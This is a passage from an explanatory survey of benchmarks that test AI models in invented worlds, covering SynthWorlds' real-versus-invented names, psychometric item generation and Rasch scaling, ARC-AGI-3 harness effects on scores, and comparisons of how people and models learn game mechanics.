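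A model wrote each page with the invented names first, to stop it adding facts from memory, and then converted the page to real names. For example, the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, has an invented counterpart called Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974. Finally, a model tried to guess the real subject of every invented page, and the researchers removed the pages whose subjects it identified. The paper's data section and summary table both list 6,290 pages in each set. The introduction lists 6,920, which is probably a slip.

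There are two tasks. The first has 1,200 questions that combine facts from several pages, such as the year in which the screenwriter of a certain *Star Trek* episode was nominated for an award. In the second, the model has to get from one page to another by following links, and has 30 steps to do so. The measure, which Gu and colleagues call the knowledge advantage gap, is simple:

gap = score with real names − score with invented names

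The table gives the gap in points. Question scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Navigation scores are success rates. The results table for the questions leaves out the two Kimi models.

| Model | Questions, no pages | Questions, one search | Questions, repeated searches | Questions, right pages supplied | Navigation, links only | Navigation, links and text |
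|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 | 31.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 | 15.4 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | – | – | – | – | 27.9 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | – | – | – | 27.4 | 16.9 |

Without any pages, the models scored close to zero on the invented questions, as expected. Letting them search once widened the gap between real and invented questions, because the search program found about 56% of the right pages in the real world and only 45% in the invented one. When the models received the right pages mixed with some irrelevant ones, they scored higher on the invented questions than on the real ones. Their difficulty with invented names therefore came mostly from finding the pages, and hardly at all from combining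 the facts on them.

Gu and colleagues say the reversal occurs because remembered facts distract the models from the text. Another possible reason is that some real questions have more than one right answer. The expected answer to the *Star Trek* question is 1971, when Harlan Ellison was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. But Ellison won that award in 1968, so a model using that fact could give a true answer and lose marks. This can't happen with Ellison's invented counterpart, because there are no facts outside the text to recall.

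In navigation, the models clearly used their memory. In 48% of the steps where GPT-5-mini saw only the links, its reasoning mentioned something that had not appeared on any page so far. One model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels. However, real names also tell a reader something even if the reader has never seen them before. The *Sytin Military Encyclopedia* became "Factoid Fount", and the Hugo Award for Best Novella became "The Storyteller's Legacy". Losing these descriptive names may explain some of the gap.

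### From matched facts to matched mechanisms

SynthWorlds matches facts across its worlds, but it contains no mechanisms. Quor's page gives a birthplace, for example, but no rule determines what would be different if Quor had been born somewhere else. Mechanisms are harder to match than facts because a fact keeps its form when the names change, whereas a new mechanism has to behave differently from the familiar one, and the new behaviour may be harder to work out.

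A matched pair of mechanisms would need the same number of parts and connections, and descriptions of about the same length. The evidence would have to narrow the possibilities equally in both, and any shortcut would have to work equally often. The device with two switches can be matched in this way. A second device keeps the switches and the relay but reverses the lamp, so that D is off when C or B is on and lit otherwise. The short rule becomes "D is off when A or B is on", and it fails in the same two cases out of twelve as before. The main difference is that the second device contradicts what people expect of switches and lamps.

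The reversed rule might also be harder simply because it contains a negation, like the "not" that a model overlooked in CounterBench. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could present both devices again with nonsense words for the parts and their states. This would remove expectations about lamps, so any remaining difference in difficulty would come from the negation.

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to matching whole worlds. It alters the rules of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, but keeps the game's 22 goals so that scores are comparable. In an altered world, trees may grow near sand, cows may attack, and mining stone may yield diamonds. A program checks that the player can reach every goal and that the world has enough of each material.

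These checks ensure that a world is playable, but not that it is as hard as the original. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to get a diamond, and making the pickaxe takes many earlier steps. If stone yields diamonds, most of those steps may be unnecessary. Tang and colleagues equate a world's difficulty with its distance from common sense, so by their standard this change makes the world harder, even though it makes diamonds easier to get.

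### Radicals and incidentals

Psychologists who test people faced this problem before AI researchers did. In automatic item generation, a program produces test questions, called items, from a set of rules. In *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space*, Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck (2026) describe the standard distinction between radicals, the features that should change an item's difficulty, and incidentals, the surface features that should not.

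*The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* gives an example from a program called MatrixDeveloper. Each item is a four-by-four grid of symbols with one cell missing. The rules behind the pattern are treated as radicals (features that affect difficulty), and the colour, shape and number of the symbols as incidentals (features that don't). If this division is correct, two people can take different items made from the same rules and face equally hard tests.

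Items produced by the same generator are often similarly difficult, at least for people. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analysed more than 300 item generators from four university courses. In most cases, the values inserted into a question made no significant difference to its difficulty. Jendryczko, Berkemeyer and Holling (2020), in *Introducing a Computerized Figural Memory Test Based on Automatic Item Generation*, found that the amount of visual information explained most of the variation in difficulty between their memory items, and that items of the same family differed little.

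But a change that looks incidental sometimes makes an item harder. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* describes an item that combined two sequences, one that multiplied by 3 and one that multiplied by 2. It was harder than others of the same type, which used 2 for both, because the different multipliers gave people one more thing to notice.

Surface features that don't affect difficulty for people may affect it for models. The alphabet, for instance, affected GPT-5's accuracy in the translation tests by Petty and colleagues. An evaluator can check for such effects more thoroughly with models than with people. Jahn and colleagues distinguish studies in which everyone sees every surface form of an item from studies in which each person sees a different selection. The first design is limited with people because they will remember an item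 they have already solved. A model that keeps no memory between sessions can attempt the same mechanism under twenty sets of names.

### MicroDYN and its cover stories

Some tests of people also use small invented systems. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, call MicroDYN the most common test of this kind. Each MicroDYN system usually has three inputs and three outputs and takes about five minutes. The test-taker changes the inputs, watches the outputs and draws a diagram of what affects what, then tries to bring the outputs to given target values.

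Each system comes with a cover story. In one version, which *Analysing Complex Problem-Solving Strategies from a Cognitive Perspective* describes, students find a sick cat and try to help it recover with two kinds of cat food. They can set each input between −2 and +2. Suppose, for illustration, that the cat's energy and weight change like this at every step:

change in energy = 2 × food A
change in weight = food A − food B

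One unit of food A raises energy by 2 and weight by 1, and one unit of food B lowers weight by 1. To raise energy by 4 and leave weight unchanged, the student needs two units of each. Knowing about cats doesn't help, because the story doesn't indicate which food does what. The same equations could describe a factory. The story is therefore an incidental, and the numbers of variables and relations are the radicals. The test starts with the simplest system and then adds variables and relations.

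MicroDYN grades the diagram and the control task separately, so a student who reaches the target by trial and error but draws a wrong diagram doesn't get full marks.

Schoppek and Fischer accept that the test is reliable but note that its validity is controversial. *When Less Is Less* argues that adding up results on many simple problems doesn't measure the ability to solve a complex one. The argument applies equally to language models. A model might understand a hundred devices with two switches and one relay each and still fail to understand one with twenty relays.

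### What one unit of difficulty does to a score

The number of variables can put systems in order of difficulty, but it doesn't reveal how much harder one is than another. Psychologists often use the Rasch model for this. It places test-takers and items on a single scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718 raised to the power *x*. If ability and difficulty are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the chance is 1/2. If the item is one unit harder, the chance is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 27%.

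A model with one unit less ability would also score 27% on the original item, so the score alone can't show whether the item is harder or the model is weaker. If an evaluator replaces a leaked world with one that is a unit harder, the next model may look less capable than the last even though it isn't. An easier replacement would show an improvement that hadn't occurred.

The same unit also costs a different number of points depending on where a model starts.

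| Success on the original item | Success on an item one unit harder |
|---|---|
| 95% | 87% |
| 73% | 50% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 10% | 4% |

The choice of scale affects how to read the gaps in SynthWorlds. In navigation with links only, GPT-5-mini fell from 50.8% to 19.8% and gpt-oss-20b from 28.6% to 13.2%. The first gap is about twice the second in percentage points, but on the Rasch scale they are much closer, at about 1.4 and 1.0 units. The conversion is rough because each percentage averages over routes of different difficulty.

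To estimate difficulty separately from ability, an evaluator has to link the tests, either by having the same models take both or by including some shared items. Suppose an older model scores 50% on world A and 27% on world B, which makes B about one unit harder for that model on a log-odds scale. If the same gap holds for a newer model that scores 73% on A, it should score about 50% on B. If it scores only 27%, A is unusually easy for it or B is unusually hard. One explanation is that the newer model trained on A.

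This reasoning assumes that all the items measure one ability. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, which presents a matrix-puzzle test, explains that the Rasch model assumes this too, and also that every item measures the ability equally strongly. Generated items can meet the assumption. *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package* reports an adequate fit for 23 of them, though the test-takers were people and the result might not hold in a larger sample.

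The estimates also need many worlds or many attempts. If a model tried each DiscoverPhysics world once and solved about half of the 11 public worlds and half of the 11 held-out ones, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty between the two sets would be about 1.7 units. A difference that large would lower a model's success rate from 50% to 16%. Testing more models would help only if they solved some worlds and failed others, and most of the models in DiscoverPhysics solved almost none.

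### Counting parts and steps

Structural measures of difficulty, such as the number of variables, the length of the longest causal chain or the number of steps in a solution, can be calculated without test-takers. Examples include grammar size and string length in RELIC, and Oblinger's settings for the complexity of an invented organism. SynthWorlds uses the number of facts that a question combines. For navigation, it uses the average number of clicks needed to reach the target by choosing links at random, which ranges from 50 to 10 million.

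The links are the same in both worlds, so each route has the same value in both. Yet GPT-5-mini succeeded more than twice as often with real names when it saw only the links. A reader who recognises the target's home country among the links can take a route that a random clicker would almost never find. Two tasks with identical structures can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for anyone who understands the names.

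Worlds with different structures may also rank differently in difficulty for people and for models. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* explains that additional operations make a matrix puzzle harder for people because they must remember each operation they find while looking for the next. An extra operation may add less difficulty for a model that can write down intermediate results. But a model may have more trouble than a person if it receives a picture as a long list of coordinates, since a person could take in the picture at a glance. Worlds matched by testing people could therefore be badly matched for models. Testing both groups on the same worlds and comparing the rankings would reveal this.

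### People as a fixed point

Testing people on an invented world can show that it is learnable from the information it provides. The ARC Prize foundation relies on such testing for its ARC-AGI benchmarks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the foundation checked ARC-AGI-2, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public, with no special training, attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it.

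A task counts as solved if two people out of ten solved it, so the common summary "humans score 100%" means that every task met this threshold, not that a typical person solves them all. On the original ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97% and 98% individually and 100% together.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a coloured grid, presses keys or clicks, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels add new mechanisms or combine old ones. ARC Prize reports that people solve every game, and a model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which program connected it to the games.

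### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the program that decides what the model sees on each turn. A long game produces more text than a model can read at once, so the harness has to leave something out. ARC Prize's Standard harness sends back earlier observations and the model's visible replies, and drops the oldest turns when space runs out. It also tells the model that it can repeat information in its replies to keep it available. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

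According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, at a cost that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts at $18,817. Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. Widely repeated reports, including one by TNW, compared the 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

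OpenAI had earlier noticed the effect in a game described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the game's first level, but Sol solved all six levels once the harness kept its reasoning and condensed old turns.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the effects of these changes by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, where the two harnesses' scores differed by 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while keeping the invitation to take notes, closed 86% of the gap. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and sending back the model's earlier reasoning closed the rest. These shares are rough because each setup had one counted run per game.

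A larger experiment in the same study shows why memory matters so much. Lencevicius generated short episodes in which the model needed a certain fact at a late step and had to choose it from ten options. The model could look the fact up again in some episodes but not in others. With the full history, a small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, was right in all 200 episodes of each type. When the harness dropped old turns, it was still right in all 200 episodes that allowed a second look, but in only 15 of the 200 that didn't. With old turns dropped, a small Claude model was also right in all 200 episodes that allowed a second look, but in none of the others, because it declined to choose once the fact was gone.

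The two types of episode were equally hard under one harness but more than 90 points apart under the other. Two worlds can therefore be matched in difficulty only for a particular harness, and a poor harness matters less in a world where players can repeat their experiments. In Alchemy, a player who has forgotten what a potion does can usually test it again, whereas Zhang's models had to predict using only the rules they had written down.

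### People and models thinking aloud

Scores don't show which parts of a game people and models find hard. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues asked paid volunteers to say what they were thinking as they played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The study compares 144 completed games by 64 people with public records of models, including 119 successful runs with custom harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments about when a player had understood a mechanism and found 97 correct.

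Liu and colleagues kept only completed games, and anyone who gave up or spent more than an hour on a game had to leave the study. The results therefore don't include a human success rate, and the players are probably better than average.

| | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions between a mechanism's first effect and the player's recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Average further actions to finish a level after recognising its main mechanisms | 95.1 | 49.2 |
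| Runs that included a rough description of a mechanism | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Information-seeking actions with no particular hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Slips, such as clicking in the wrong place | 136 | 7 |

People seem to need many more actions than models to understand a mechanism, but a key press takes them little effort, and some may have understood the mechanism long before they said so. Their rough descriptions are more informative than the number of actions. One person described an enemy as following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without knowing how long it waited before each move. A model playing the same game recorded an enemy's route as five exact coordinates and worked out that a round trip took eight moves. A world that depended on exact timing might therefore be harder for people, and one too large to record in detail might be harder for models.

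The models also accepted 593 false conclusions about mechanisms, while people accepted 15. Both groups later corrected about three-quarters of their false conclusions. Liu and colleagues warn that the models' mistakes are easier to find because models write down their beliefs as explicit claims.

Both people and models brought relevant knowledge to the games. Players compared something in the game to an outside system in about a quarter of the human runs and a fifth of the model runs. One person took an object for a teleport pipe like those in *Mario* games, and models recognised versions of peg solitaire and the puzzle *Lights Out*. Models also identified between 7% and 11% of mechanisms before the mechanisms first took effect, compared with 4% for people. The models may have guessed well, but the games are public, so they may also have been in the training data. Prior exposure can help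 people too, since a game based on *Lights Out* is easier for anyone who has played the original.

Liu and colleagues recommend that future games contradict familiar expectations, as Mars does, and include hidden states and delayed effects. Delayed effects would make the choice of harness matter even more, because a harness that drops old turns may discard the record of a cause before its effect appears.
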